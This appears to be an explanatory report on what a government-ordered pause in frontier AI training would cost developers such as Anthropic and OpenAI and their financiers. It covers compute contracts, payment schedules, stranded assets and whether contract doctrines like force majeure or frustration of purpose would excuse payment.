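# What a mandatory AI pause would cost developers and their financiers

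## What would a mandatory pause stop, and who pays for AI computing?

A mandatory AI pause is a binding government order to stop specified AI development for a period, as opposed to a company's own decision to stop. As of early December 2026, no government had issued one. The cost matters because developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic commit to renting computing capacity years ahead, and other firms borrow to build it. An order to stop training would not provide money to meet these commitments. Without a precedent, any estimate of the damage has to rely on company filings, market events, economic models and government-ordered halts in other industries.

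In May 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for computing capacity. Either side could end the agreement on 90 days' notice, according to the securities filing behind Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). If a government ordered Anthropic to stop training, the monthly payments would still be due. Even if Anthropic gave notice the same day, it would owe roughly $3.75 billion before the contract ended, and it would lose machines it might badly want back when the order lapsed.

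This example overstates the waste somewhat. Anthropic rents the SpaceX capacity mainly for inference, which means running finished models to answer customers' requests, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. A halt to training would leave most of those machines busy. But the 90-day exit is generous compared with most of Anthropic's commitments. About 80% of an earlier $518 billion total of planned infrastructure spending was either non-cancellable or take-or-pay, meaning that the buyer owes a minimum sum whether or not it uses the capacity, according to a Reuters report relayed by IBTimes UK in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*.

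### What each kind of order would stop

People use "pause" for orders of very different width, and the width decides most of the cost. Three cases cover the useful range.

A research-agent pause, the narrowest kind, stops AI systems from doing AI research but lets people keep training models and companies keep selling existing ones. A training pause stops new frontier training (the training of the most capable models) and the experiments that support it, but released models stay on sale. A broad freeze is a training pause plus a ban on adding data-center capacity. The table compares these with the bans on data-center construction that many American localities have passed, which people sometimes group with AI pauses.

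| Activity | Research-agent pause | Training pause | Broad freeze | Local construction ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems doing AI research | Stops | Stops where it feeds frontier training | Stops where it feeds frontier training | Continues |
| Frontier training run by people | Continues | Stops | Stops | Continues |
| Selling released models | Continues | Continues | Continues | Continues |
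| Adding data-center capacity | Continues | Continues | Stops | Stops in that locality |

Under a research-agent pause, the developer pays the same computing bill but can still give the machines to its human researchers or use them to serve customers. Its loss comes mostly from slower progress, which delays income. The length of the delay depends on whether people can make good use of that many machines, which is less clear the more of the research AI systems were already doing.

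A training pause idles most of a developer's research compute, the capacity it uses for training, experiments and internal AI agents. The developer still has to pay for that capacity and its research staff, and it releases its next model late. It can use some of the idle capacity to serve customers, but only to the extent that they want more of the existing models.

A broad freeze would affect companies that have never trained a model, including builders with half-finished data centers, lenders who counted on rent from opening day, and chip makers with unfilled orders. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, in *Policymakers Consider Temporary Pause on AI Data Center Construction* (2026), lists some of the costs of delaying a project, among them idle labor, equipment storage and preservation, and extended insurance and bonding. A rise in the value of existing data centers might offset some of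 these losses. John Lloyd of the asset manager Janus Henderson argued, in The Business Times' *Cracks emerge in AI borrowing boom*, that slower financing of new projects makes existing AI infrastructure more valuable, but he was assuming that developers still want to train. A broad freeze would reduce demand for training capacity as well as the supply of new sites, so whether a finished data center gained or lost value would depend on how much of its capacity could be used to serve models.

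Local construction bans impose only the building part of a pause. More than 100 American localities had enacted one by May 2026, according to Troutman Pepper Locke, and a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would stop the building or upgrading of sites of 20 megawatts or more nationwide. Neither the local bans nor the bill would shut down machines that are already running. A developer that cannot build in one county can still train models in the next, and under the federal bill it could keep training in every existing data center.

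Some proposals fall outside the three cases. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher favor a Halt, their term for a global moratorium on both the development and the deployment of frontier systems. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects advanced AI to end in catastrophe by default. Because a Halt covers deployment, it could also reduce the sales that pay for computing, which makes it financially different from even a broad freeze.

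At the other end, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes a law under which a much more capable new model could not help to build its successors for an initial 60 to 90 days, except for safety work. That is narrower than a research-agent pause. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), Gould and Bostock (2026) point out that research would continue with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Yet his outline would also let regulators block training runs that pose an unacceptable risk, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. For the company affected, a blocked run would be much like a training pause.

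No mandatory pause has become law. The companies themselves chose the halts of 2026. OpenAI paused training in September (Wilson, *Calls for AI safeguards grow as OpenAI pauses training*, 2026), and Anthropic postponed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks (UNN, *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model*). A presidential order in June set up a voluntary review that gave the government no power to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). The safety accord that six companies signed at the White House in September got its first deadlines on December 3, but it carries no penalty for missing them (Faisal, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, 2026).

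### Who owes whom

The money for AI computing passes through several hands, and each pair of hands has its own contract.

Payment for AI computing starts with customers, who pay developers mostly by usage. Anthropic warned investors that its revenue is largely consumption-based while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed, as NDTV Profit reported in *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, concluded more bluntly that its customers can leave at any time. A developer therefore cannot count on much revenue beyond what it has earned from past usage.

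The developer in turn owes the company that supplies the capacity. That supplier may be a hyperscaler (one of the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google) or a neocloud, a smaller company that borrows to buy accelerators (chips built for AI computing) and rents them out. Anthropic's computing agreements run from one to 20 years, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity*.

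A hyperscaler that owns its data centers pays no rent on them, but it has already spent the money to build or buy them. CoreWeave, the best-known neocloud, leases its data centers. According to The Business Times, it buys the chips, signs contracts of 15 years or more with data-center owners, and sublets to customers such as Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI for shorter terms. Some investors compare it to WeWork, which did the same with offices. CoreWeave does not dispute the lease terms, but it rejects the comparison.

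Banks, bondholders, and the investment funds and insurers whose loans are called private credit lend money for the building and the chips. They often lend to a special-purpose vehicle, a separate company that exists to own one project and borrow against it. In October 2026, Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and Blackstone agreed to finance a new company of this kind in a $63 billion deal. The new company will buy Broadcom chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic, with deliveries from 2027, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*. Anthropic will pay rent to this company, which owes the lenders, with no cloud company in between.

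Lenders expect interest and principal on fixed dates, even when a project is late. Oracle's schedule has become tight without any AI pause. It borrowed $38 billion from a group of banks in 2025 for sites in Texas and Wisconsin, and planned to repay the Texas money partly from the profits of the Wisconsin site, which it expected to open by 2028. State power regulators have since pushed back their timetable, and the research firm Aterio now thinks the site is less likely to open before 2029. According to The Business Times, that is only a year before the debt comes due. A broad freeze would cause similar delays at every unfinished site at once.

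Chip makers are usually paid on delivery, so a pause would mainly threaten their future orders. Broadcom is an exception because it has promised the financiers of the $63 billion deal that it will cover part of any shortfall if Anthropic fails to pay. Under a separate agreement, it may also lend Anthropic up to $42 billion for lease payments, in the form of notes that can convert into shares.

The terms along the chain are badly matched. Customers can leave at once. Accelerators stay profitable for a few years, and Anthropic has signed one computing lease for five. The building contract can run for 15 years or more. A six-month pause would use up a tenth of a five-year chip's life but only a thirtieth of a 15-year lease, so it would do the most harm, proportionally, to the asset that ages fastest. A developer could protect itself by renting for shorter periods, but it would pay more. Anthropic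 bought $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments in the third quarter of 2026 and told investors that this capacity costs significantly more than capacity under multi-year contracts, as Rijo reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026).

### Stranded assets and double counting

A stranded asset loses much of its value before the end of its planned life because rules, demand or technology change. Data-center investors already worry about a similar risk. In Marketplace's *Tech stocks fall over concerns about data center debt*, Steven Kaplan, who teaches finance at the University of Chicago, describes the "residual risk" as whether a data center will still have value when its tenant's lease ends, in perhaps five years. A pause could make investors face that question sooner.

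However, a chip that sits idle for three months and then returns to use is not stranded, although its owner has lost three months of its useful life. An asset is stranded only if the pause is long compared with its remaining life, or if demand for it has disappeared by the time the pause ends. Buildings and grid connections can withstand a pause better than chips can. Among chips, those with few possible users are more exposed. Andrew Giudici of the rating agency KBRA said Google's TPUs carry a higher re-leasing risk than Nvidia's processors because they suit a narrower set of users, UA.News reported.

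Stranding is also only one way to lose money, and four measures of loss should not simply be added together because they measure different things. Cash still owed is what contracts require someone to pay during the pause. Value lost by idle equipment is the fall in what the machines could earn or sell for while idle. Economists call this economic depreciation, and it can differ from the figure in the accounts. Income forgone is what the developer would have earned from the work it could not do. A fall in share prices reflects investors' current guess at how all of this will affect profits for years ahead.

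A hypothetical example shows how these overlap. A company buys accelerators for $60 million, expects them to last five years, and rents them to a developer for $1.2 million a month. About $1 million of each month's rent covers the chips' depreciation, and the other $200,000 covers interest and profit. The government then halts training for six months, during which the chips sit idle and the developer keeps paying rent.

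Valued at the rent, the loss is $7.2 million, and the developer bears all of it, having paid that rent and received nothing useful in return. The chips also lost $6 million in value, but adding that to the rent, for a total of $13.2 million, would count the depreciation twice, because the rent already compensated the owner for it. The owner is as well off as it would have been without the pause.

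Now let the developer stop paying. The owner is short $7.2 million, the developer has saved $7.2 million, and the total loss has not changed. The contract settles who bears it. Adding the interest that the owner owes its bank would count part of the same money yet again, since the owner was going to pay that interest out of the rent. (The example leaves out electricity, which idle chips save, and assumes that nobody finds another use for them. If the developer could serve customers with them instead, the loss would shrink by whatever that brought in.)

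The developer would have owed the rent with or without the pause, so the order deprives it only of the use of the chips. If it had expected those six months of work to bring in $9 million, it loses $9 million. Adding the $7.2 million of rent to get $16.2 million would overstate the loss, because the developer would have paid that rent out of the $9 million anyway. Rent is a reasonable substitute when nobody knows what the unfinished model would have earned, which is most of the time. Some of that income may also be delayed rather than lost. If the developer's shares lose $9 million in value on the day of the order, that drop reflects investors' estimate of the same loss and should not be added to it.

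The total cost of a pause counts each loss once, for whoever finally bears it, and payments between the parties cancel out. The figures before cancelling still matter for judging whether anyone along the chain would run out of cash. Anthropic had $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases in its November filing, $70.7 billion of it due in the year to September 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). A lender needs to know the $70.7 billion because Anthropic has to pay it whatever a regulator does. Either number would far overstate what a pause would destroy, since much of the capacity would keep serving customers and much of the rest is for years that a short pause would not affect.

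## What must developers pay even if they stop?

Under contracts it has already signed, Anthropic must pay $70.7 billion in the coming year, by September 2027. That is about twice its revenue over the previous 12 months, which was roughly $35 billion, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Anthropic would still owe most of this money if training were paused, unless the law excused it from paying. How much it would waste depends on which payments fall due during the pause and how each contract treats unused capacity.

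Anthropic is the best-documented case because it had to disclose its obligations before selling shares to the public in November 2026. Its registration statement of October 26, the document that US companies file before listing, included a table of these obligations without any numbers. The amended version of November 2 put the total at $895.4 billion, plus an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion under arrangements without fixed dollar amounts, according to the National Law Review. An amendment of November 10 raised the main total to $900.9 billion and kept the extra estimate separate, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*.

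### Why the totals differ

Before November, journalists had to work from drafts or add up the individual contracts. Their totals ranged from $417 billion to $807 billion, mostly because they counted different things.

Of the $518 billion in Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, a total that came from a confidential draft, 80% is non-cancellable or take-or-pay. The amounts for Google ($111.1 billion), Amazon ($110 billion), Microsoft ($31.4 billion) and chip leases related to Broadcom ($161.2 billion) add up to that share. The rest is up to $84.5 billion for SpaceX and a little over $20 billion for AMD.

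The $417 billion, which UA.News took from Fortune, covered agreements with computing suppliers that begin in 2026 or 2027. UA.News dates the figure to the end of 2025, which is hard to reconcile with the Amazon and SpaceX deals that Anthropic signed in 2026. Anthropic had also reserved capacity for 2028 to 2031 for $125 billion to $150 billion. These reservations probably became the $150 billion to $175 billion that the November table excludes.

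Kahn counted at least $475 billion of cloud purchases, including those from the neoclouds Nscale and Lambda. Chip leases brought his total to as much as $750 billion. The $417 billion figure almost certainly leaves out chip leases too, because Kahn's count of cloud contracts alone exceeds it. It is unclear why the two cloud figures differ by $58 billion.

The contracts in the October filing could cost up to $807 billion, according to a New York Times tally reported in Muppidi and Hirsch's *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business*. This was the highest of the early counts, and MarketWatch published the same number. IBTimes UK cautioned that it mixes firm commitments with spending that may never happen.

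That leaves a gap of $377 billion between the September draft and the November table. Supplier figures in Muppidi and Huang's *Future in motion* explain some of it. The SpaceX deal had grown by $36 billion, Google's by $10 billion and Microsoft's by $13.5 billion. Fluidstack and Lambda, neoclouds outside the original six partners, account for another $91 billion. Nscale accounts for as much as $45 billion more, based on the combined figure for Nscale and Lambda in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast*.

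Kahn's totals also imply chip leases of up to $275 billion, about $114 billion more than in September. The roughly $70 billion still unexplained probably includes long data-center leases, such as the 20-year lease in Kentucky that the operator TeraWulf disclosed in July, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. The reconciliation is rough because several figures are upper limits. Some of the growth comes from new contracts and some from suppliers that the September count left out.

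### How the contracts work

Anthropic could leave some of its main contracts much more easily than others. The amounts in the table come from Muppidi and Huang and from Reuters. The exit terms come from Reuters and from AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), a tally of signed computing contracts. The end dates for the Google and Microsoft contracts come from the September draft, written when both deals were smaller.

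| Supplier | Amount | Runs until | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | July 2033 | If Google commits a material breach and does not fix it |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | April 2036 | If Amazon commits a material breach and does not fix it |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | May 2033 | As above, or for certain tranches that Microsoft fails to deliver |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | On 90 days' notice, from 2027 |
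| Broadcom chip leases | $161.2 billion (September) | About five years per lease | Only in case of default |

Under the Amazon contract, Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud between May 2026 and April 2036. According to Mint, Anthropic must pay Amazon any shortfall, a payment called a true-up. If Anthropic used only $95 billion of computing over the ten years, it would owe another $15 billion and get nothing for it. The Google contract has a similar term.

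The minimum might cost Anthropic little in a short pause, depending on when Amazon checks it. The $110 billion averages $11 billion a year. If Anthropic would otherwise have spent at that rate, and a six-month training pause halved its use of Amazon's machines, it would fall $2.75 billion behind, and Amazon would go without that money during the pause. If Amazon compares spending with the minimum only once, in 2036, Anthropic would have years to catch up and would owe no true-up if it did. It probably would, since it told investors that it has consistently had more customer demand than computing to meet it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

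But if the contract also sets yearly minimums, Anthropic would have to pay the $2.75 billion at the end of that year and could not recover it. Mint and the Hindustan Times both describe the minimum only as a total for the whole term, so it is plausible but not certain that there are no yearly minimums. The same uncertainty applies to the Google contract, under which Anthropic would have three fewer years to catch up.

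The SpaceX deal, which Anthropic has enlarged several times since the first agreement in May 2026, works more like ordinary rent. The fees will reach about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026, the Hindustan Times reported. Anthropic can give 90 days' notice from 2027, but those 90 days would cost $9.3 billion at the full rate. Giving notice on the first day would save half of the $18.6 billion otherwise due in a six-month pause, but nothing during a pause of less than three months.

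Chip leases give developers the least flexibility. Each quarter's rent covers use of the chips only in that quarter, so Anthropic cannot carry unused time forward. Neither side can cancel except after a default.

Anthropic can, however, postpone some of the cash payments by giving Broadcom convertible notes, up to the agreed $42 billion, instead of quarterly rent. According to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026), the notes carry 9% annual interest, which Broadcom adds to the principal every quarter. If Anthropic paid a $1 billion bill this way and left the note outstanding for three years, it would owe about $1.31 billion. Anthropic cannot draw the $42 billion as cash or use it for anything except the rent.

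During a pause, the notes would help Anthropic pay the bills it could not reduce. But notes issued during what the agreement calls a "Breach Period" carry 13% interest, and the same $1 billion would then grow to about $1.47 billion. According to UA.News, the higher rate applies if Anthropic misses revenue conditions in the agreement. Holders could also convert the notes into Anthropic shares at 85% of the market price, which would dilute existing shareholders more. A pause that hurt revenue enough could therefore make the notes more expensive when Anthropic most needed them.

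Other suppliers also lend to Anthropic, and a pause could interrupt some of those loans. Mint reported that Amazon has agreed to provide up to $15 billion, in steps of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches specified amounts of computing capacity. A broad freeze could stop Anthropic from reaching them. Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets, according to Rijo, and a long training pause could keep Anthropic from meeting those targets.

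### When the payments fall due

A pause affects only the payments that fall due while it lasts. Of the $900.9 billion, Anthropic expects $451.6 billion to come due before the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Substantially all of the rest falls between 2031 and 2045. If the $451.6 billion counts from the end of September 2026 and so includes the first year's $70.7 billion, the schedule looks like this:

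| Period | Payments due | Average per six months |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $35 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $59 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | $449.3 billion | $15 billion |

Actual payments will be less even than these averages, but the averages still suggest that a six-month pause in 2029 would coincide with far larger bills than one in early 2027. Using a different method, Tom's Hardware estimated that Anthropic's five largest deals would cost about $103 billion a year once suppliers had delivered everything. That is similar to the roughly $117 billion a year that the table implies for all contracts from late 2027 to 2030. The table's figures drop after 2030, but they cover only existing contracts, and Anthropic will presumably sign more.

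Anthropic can also cut more from the first year's bill than from later ones. SpaceX is the only large supplier it can leave at short notice, and the SpaceX fees make up roughly half of the $70.7 billion, if that figure includes them. The Google, Amazon and Microsoft contracts, which all run past 2030, make up a larger share of the later bills, as do the leases on Broadcom chips that arrive from 2027.

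These bills are much larger than Anthropic's recent spending. Its computing and infrastructure expenses were about $18.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Observer, or roughly $2.1 billion a month. The payments due in the following 12 months average $5.9 billion a month. Some of the increase may arise because accounting treats expenses and cash payments differently, especially for leases, but most of it reflects real growth in spending. Anthropic expects to have more than 3.5 gigawatts of computing power in 2026 and wants to double that in 2027, Muppidi and Huang reported.

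A training pause would not stop these deliveries. Suppliers would keep finishing data centers and installing chips, and Anthropic would start paying for each new batch while it had less work for the machines. A broad freeze would probably reduce Anthropic's payments during the pause, because some of the capacity would never arrive. SpaceX charges different fees while it is still adding capacity, and Anthropic could drop certain tranches if Microsoft failed to deliver them. Builders and their lenders would lose whatever income Anthropic no longer had to pay.

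### What customers owe Anthropic

Anthropic's customers, many of whom can leave at short notice, have promised it far less than it has promised its suppliers. Usage-based sales made up 79% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, Observer reported. At the end of June, customers had contracted for about $10.8 billion in revenue that Anthropic had not yet earned (its "remaining performance obligations"), according to Kahn. Even if all of it came in within a year, it would cover about eight weeks of the payments due to suppliers.

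Five customers supplied about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Muppidi and Hirsch. Losing one of them might cost the company several billion dollars a year without reducing its minimum payments to Google and Amazon.

So far this flexibility has benefited Anthropic. Customers covered by its retention measure, which excludes fixed-price consumer plans, spent about nine times as much in the third quarter of 2026 as they had a year earlier, according to Observer. Companies that started small and could spend freely may have increased their spending faster than they would have under fixed contracts. Computing suppliers, by contrast, want a long commitment first because they have to raise money for buildings and chips before they can deliver anything.

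The arrangement depends on continued revenue growth. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Four such quarters would bring in about $68 billion, slightly less than the $70.7 billion due to suppliers in the year to September 2027, even before paying employees. From late 2027 the scheduled payments average about $117 billion a year. A pause could therefore put Anthropic in difficulty by holding revenue at its current level, even if no customers left. The company had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before it raised more by selling shares, so the strain would take time to show.

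Anthropic acknowledged the dependence when it told investors in its prospectus, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly". Kahn reported that the company has been trying to narrow the mismatch by offering cheaper usage to business customers that sign multi-year contracts with fixed minimums. Such contracts would make its income during a pause more secure, but customers that expect a pause or falling prices have less reason to sign them.

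### OpenAI's commitments

OpenAI's obligations are probably of similar size, but the evidence is much weaker. Its filing for a share offering is confidential, so outsiders have to estimate the total from suppliers' disclosures, company announcements and press reports.

AIStockWire counts $730.4 billion in signed OpenAI contracts, at face value and including some sums that are only upper limits. About $300 billion of this is with Oracle for the Stargate data-center project. OpenAI committed another $250 billion to Microsoft's Azure cloud when it restructured in October 2025. Amazon's share is about $138 billion, after subtracting Anthropic's $110 billion from the tally's combined figure for OpenAI and Anthropic. The remaining $42 billion or so is with other suppliers, presumably including CoreWeave.

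The tally is a secondary source and may be too low. Its figure for Anthropic is $671.5 billion, about a quarter below Anthropic's own total. Its OpenAI figure can't be checked the same way because there is no company table for OpenAI. The frequently cited figure of $750 billion is a spending plan, so it can't serve as a check either. *Anthropic’s $517B vs OpenAI’s $750B Compute Race* (Parekh, 2026) compares that plan with Anthropic's signed deals, but a company can cut a plan without owing anyone compensation.

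The cancellation terms of most OpenAI contracts in the tally are not public. They are likely to be strict, because Oracle would have trouble borrowing against a contract that its customer could end at will, but nobody outside the companies and their financiers can confirm that. The payment schedule is not public either. If the payments were spread like Anthropic's, about 8% of the total, or $57 billion, would fall due in the first year. This is only an illustration, and the timing of the Oracle payments in particular depends on when the sites open.

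Oracle's first site, in Abilene, Texas, is nearly complete, and OpenAI trained its GPT-6 Astra model there, according to UA.News' *Oracle says OpenAI contract is fully funded*. A second large Texas campus, in Shackelford County, has its permits. The two companies plan 4.5 gigawatts of capacity beyond Abilene. A training pause would directly affect Abilene, while a broad freeze would mostly affect capacity that OpenAI may not yet be paying for.

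In November 2026, Oracle said its OpenAI contract was fully funded and called any media reports to the contrary "incorrect and wrong" (Dina, 2026, *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*). It had just raised about $10 billion by selling shares and about $10 billion in debt. The statement concerns Oracle's ability to pay for construction, not OpenAI's ability to pay Oracle afterwards. The new debt makes OpenAI's payments more important to Oracle.

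OpenAI's revenue is also uncertain. The Financial Times reported in October that the company had told investors its annualized revenue was approaching $50 billion, though a figure of about $70 billion had circulated a few weeks earlier. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) explained that investors had inflated the number to make it comparable with Anthropic's, which includes sales through cloud partners. At the lower figure, OpenAI's signed contracts equal nearly 15 years of current revenue. Anthropic's equal about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter pace, but the comparison is rough because the two companies count sales differently.

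The suppliers' filings do not fill all the gaps. CoreWeave announced a deal with Anthropic, reportedly worth $6.8 billion, in a press release but did not mention it in any of its securities filings, according to Cape Fear Advisors. A deal of that size makes little difference to Anthropic's total, but OpenAI's total depends heavily on disclosures of this kind.

### Why Google and Meta are in a different position

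Google and Meta also spend heavily on computing, but they earn most of their money from advertising, which a training pause would not stop. They could use that income to pay for idle machines for as long as the pause lasted. They also have the means and credit history to buy chips and build data centers themselves, as Muppidi and Huang pointed out, while OpenAI and Anthropic have had to rely on others. Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade, according to thezvi.

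Google and Meta own much of what they use, so a pause would leave them mainly with idle equipment they had already bought, and with fewer outside bills. Meta also rents some capacity, under signed contracts that AIStockWire puts at $65.2 billion, less than a tenth of OpenAI's. Meta would still owe that money during a pause, but it could pay without selling AI services.

Google is both a competitor of Anthropic and one of its largest suppliers. If a government stopped training everywhere, Google's own research machines would stand idle, but Anthropic would still have to meet its $121.3 billion minimum by 2033. Google would still not come out ahead, because it also owns a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion at the share offering price, and that stake would lose value if Anthropic became less able to pay its bills.

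## Would a government order release anyone from these contracts?

A training pause would probably leave developers owing nearly everything they owe today. American courts rarely excuse a duty to pay money because a government order has made the purchase less useful, and suppliers could still deliver the computing capacity. A broad freeze, by contrast, would forbid work that builders had promised to do, and some of their customers could then cancel.

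A court would look first at the contract. If the contract did not settle the question, the court would apply default rules, which vary somewhat by state. New York's rules matter most because businesses choose its law more often than any other (Johnston 2025, *An Economic Perspective on Contractual Excuse*).

### What each excuse requires

A force majeure clause excuses or delays performance after listed events outside the parties' control. According to Johnston, a party relying on one has to show that the event is on the list and that the clause excuses the particular duty it failed to perform. Tenants who stopped paying rent during the COVID-19 closures of 2020 had little trouble showing that a closure order counted as a government regulation, but many lost because the clause did not cover rent. Hugo Boss's New York lease, for example, excused delays by both landlord and tenant, except in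 paying money the tenant owed.

A change-in-law clause sets out who pays, or who may leave the contract, if a new law makes the deal illegal or more expensive. Such clauses are common in long-term infrastructure contracts. The party invoking one must show that the new rule meets the clause's definition and has the required effect on cost or performance. A change-in-law clause could help a developer more than a force majeure clause, because it can lower the price rather than only postpone a duty. Neither clause would normally help a company that paused voluntarily, as OpenAI did in September 2026.

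If a contract has no suitable clause, a party can claim impracticability, meaning that an event made its performance impossible or unreasonably difficult. Section 264 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary of American contract law that courts often follow, applies this doctrine to government orders. The party must show that complying with the order prevented it from performing, that it was not at fault and that it had not accepted the risk. *Governmental regulations or orders* (2020), a guide by the law firm Reed Smith, says the doctrine applies when the parties had little or no reason to expect the change in law.

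Section 2-615 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that nearly every state has adopted, has a similar rule for sellers of goods. The rule could protect a chip maker if a government forbade deliveries. But its text does not excuse buyers from paying, and it does not cover services, which usually include renting cloud capacity.

Frustration of purpose, under section 265 of the Restatement, applies when both sides can still perform but one no longer gets what it made the contract for. That party must show that it was not at fault and that its principal purpose was substantially defeated by an event both sides had assumed would not happen. Courts are stricter than this wording suggests. In *The Gap Inc. v. Ponte Gadea New York LLC* (2021), the federal judge Swain wrote that in New York the event must be "wholly unforeseeable" and make the contract valueless to the party.

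### Applying the excuses to a training pause

A developer could not easily claim impracticability, because its main duty under a computing contract is to pay, and a pause order would not stop it from paying. The contract allows it to train models but does not require it to. Johnston found a surprising number of COVID-19 opinions that misapplied impossibility and impracticability. In one, a New York court discussed whether a restaurant could open, although the disputed duty was to pay rent.

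Who bears the loss could depend on whom the order addresses. If regulators told data-center owners to switch off certain machines, the supplier could no longer deliver them, and the developer would normally not have to pay for the missing capacity. If the order were addressed to developers instead, they would bear the loss.

Frustration of purpose is the best argument for release. The developer would be paying for machines it had rented to build a new model, which the pause would prevent it from doing. But it could still use them to serve customers, and courts have long refused relief when a contract is still useful for something else.

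In *Lloyd v. Murphy*, Traynor (1944) describes two cases arising from Prohibition. One California tenant had a lease that allowed only a saloon, and the court released him when alcohol became illegal. Another had leased premises for a saloon and cigar store, with permission to sublet space to a bootblack. That tenant still owed $650 a month, although Prohibition had destroyed the main purpose of the lease.

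Traynor, a justice of the California Supreme Court, was deciding a case whose facts resemble a training pause. William Murphy had leased a showroom in Beverly Hills in August 1941 to sell new cars. On January 1, 1942, the federal government ordered new-car sales to stop, though within weeks it allowed sales to military and other priority buyers. The landlords told Murphy he could use or sublet the building for any legitimate business, and offered to lower the rent if he could not operate profitably. He left anyway, and the court held that he owed the rent, less whatever the landlords collected from new tenants.

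If a contract reserved a cluster for training, the cloud supplier could do what Murphy's landlords did and weaken the developer's argument by letting the developer use the cluster to serve customers or sublet it. The developer might not find enough customers, but Traynor and Swain both treated lower profits as no excuse. A developer would have the best case if it had rented a training-only cluster and the supplier refused to allow any other use.

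Murphy also lost because he should have foreseen the risk. Congress had authorized the president to mobilize industry more than a year before Murphy signed the lease, and people were rushing to buy cars because they expected restrictions. A supplier could similarly argue that an AI developer accepted the risk of a pause if it knew of proposals for one and did not negotiate protection. Researchers had proposed a global halt in 2025, before Anthropic signed its large Amazon and SpaceX contracts, and by late 2026 Anthropic's chief executive wanted regulators to be able to block dangerous training runs.

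A developer would have an even weaker case for frustration if the pause were short. Swain cites a New York ruling that a four-month closure did not frustrate a five-year lease, and a six-month pause would take up only slightly more of a five-year chip lease. She also cites a case in which a court did find a lease frustrated, where the tenant had to wait nearly three years for a public sewer before it could open a restaurant. A training pause of that length would give the developer a better argument, at least for machines it could not use for anything else.

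Even a developer that won its case might only postpone its obligations. Under section 269 of the Restatement, which *Reemergence of the Doctrine of Temporary Impracticality or Frustration* (Seyfarth, 2020) discusses, a temporary obstacle normally suspends a duty while it lasts and leaves the rest of the contract in force.

### How tenants fared after the 2020 closures

Gap, the clothing chain, tried five arguments to avoid paying rent on two stores in Manhattan. It had closed them in March 2020, a few days before New York State ordered non-essential businesses to send all their staff home. Judge Swain rejected the frustration-of-purpose argument partly because Gap had offered curbside pickup at these stores and had let shoppers back into some of its other Manhattan stores.

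The lease's force majeure definition also hurt Gap's case. Because it mentioned government controls in a public emergency, Gap could not call them unforeseeable. But the lease used the definition only to allow more time to fix defaults other than unpaid rent. A developer could have the same problem if its contract listed government orders but still required payment. A New York appeals court reached the same result on a different Gap lease, according to New York Appellate Digest (2022).

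Hitz Restaurant Group did better in Illinois because its lease had a more generous force majeure clause, which applied when government orders "prevented or delayed, retarded or hindered" either side's performance and did not clearly exclude rent. In *Hitz Restaurant Group* (2020), the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Northern District of Illinois held that the governor's March 16 order triggered the clause. Hitz still owed all of its March rent, which had come due before the order. It also owed at least 25% of its rent for April, May and June because it could sell take-out food.

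The 25% was a provisional minimum based on the share of the floor space, mainly the kitchen, that Hitz admitted it could have used. The law firm Blank Rome quotes the court's broader principle that Hitz's rent should fall "in proportion to its reduced ability to generate revenue".

Even with a clause like this, a developer might save little. Suppose it rents machines for $100 million a month and uses 60% of them for training, which a pause then stops. If the court counted all the machines that the developer could still lawfully use for other work, as the Hitz court counted the restaurant's kitchen, the developer would owe the full $100 million. If the court measured revenue instead, the result might be the same, because training earns nothing until the developer releases the model. The developer would get substantial relief only if the court took account of machines for which the developer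 could find no other work, or of the delay in income from the model.

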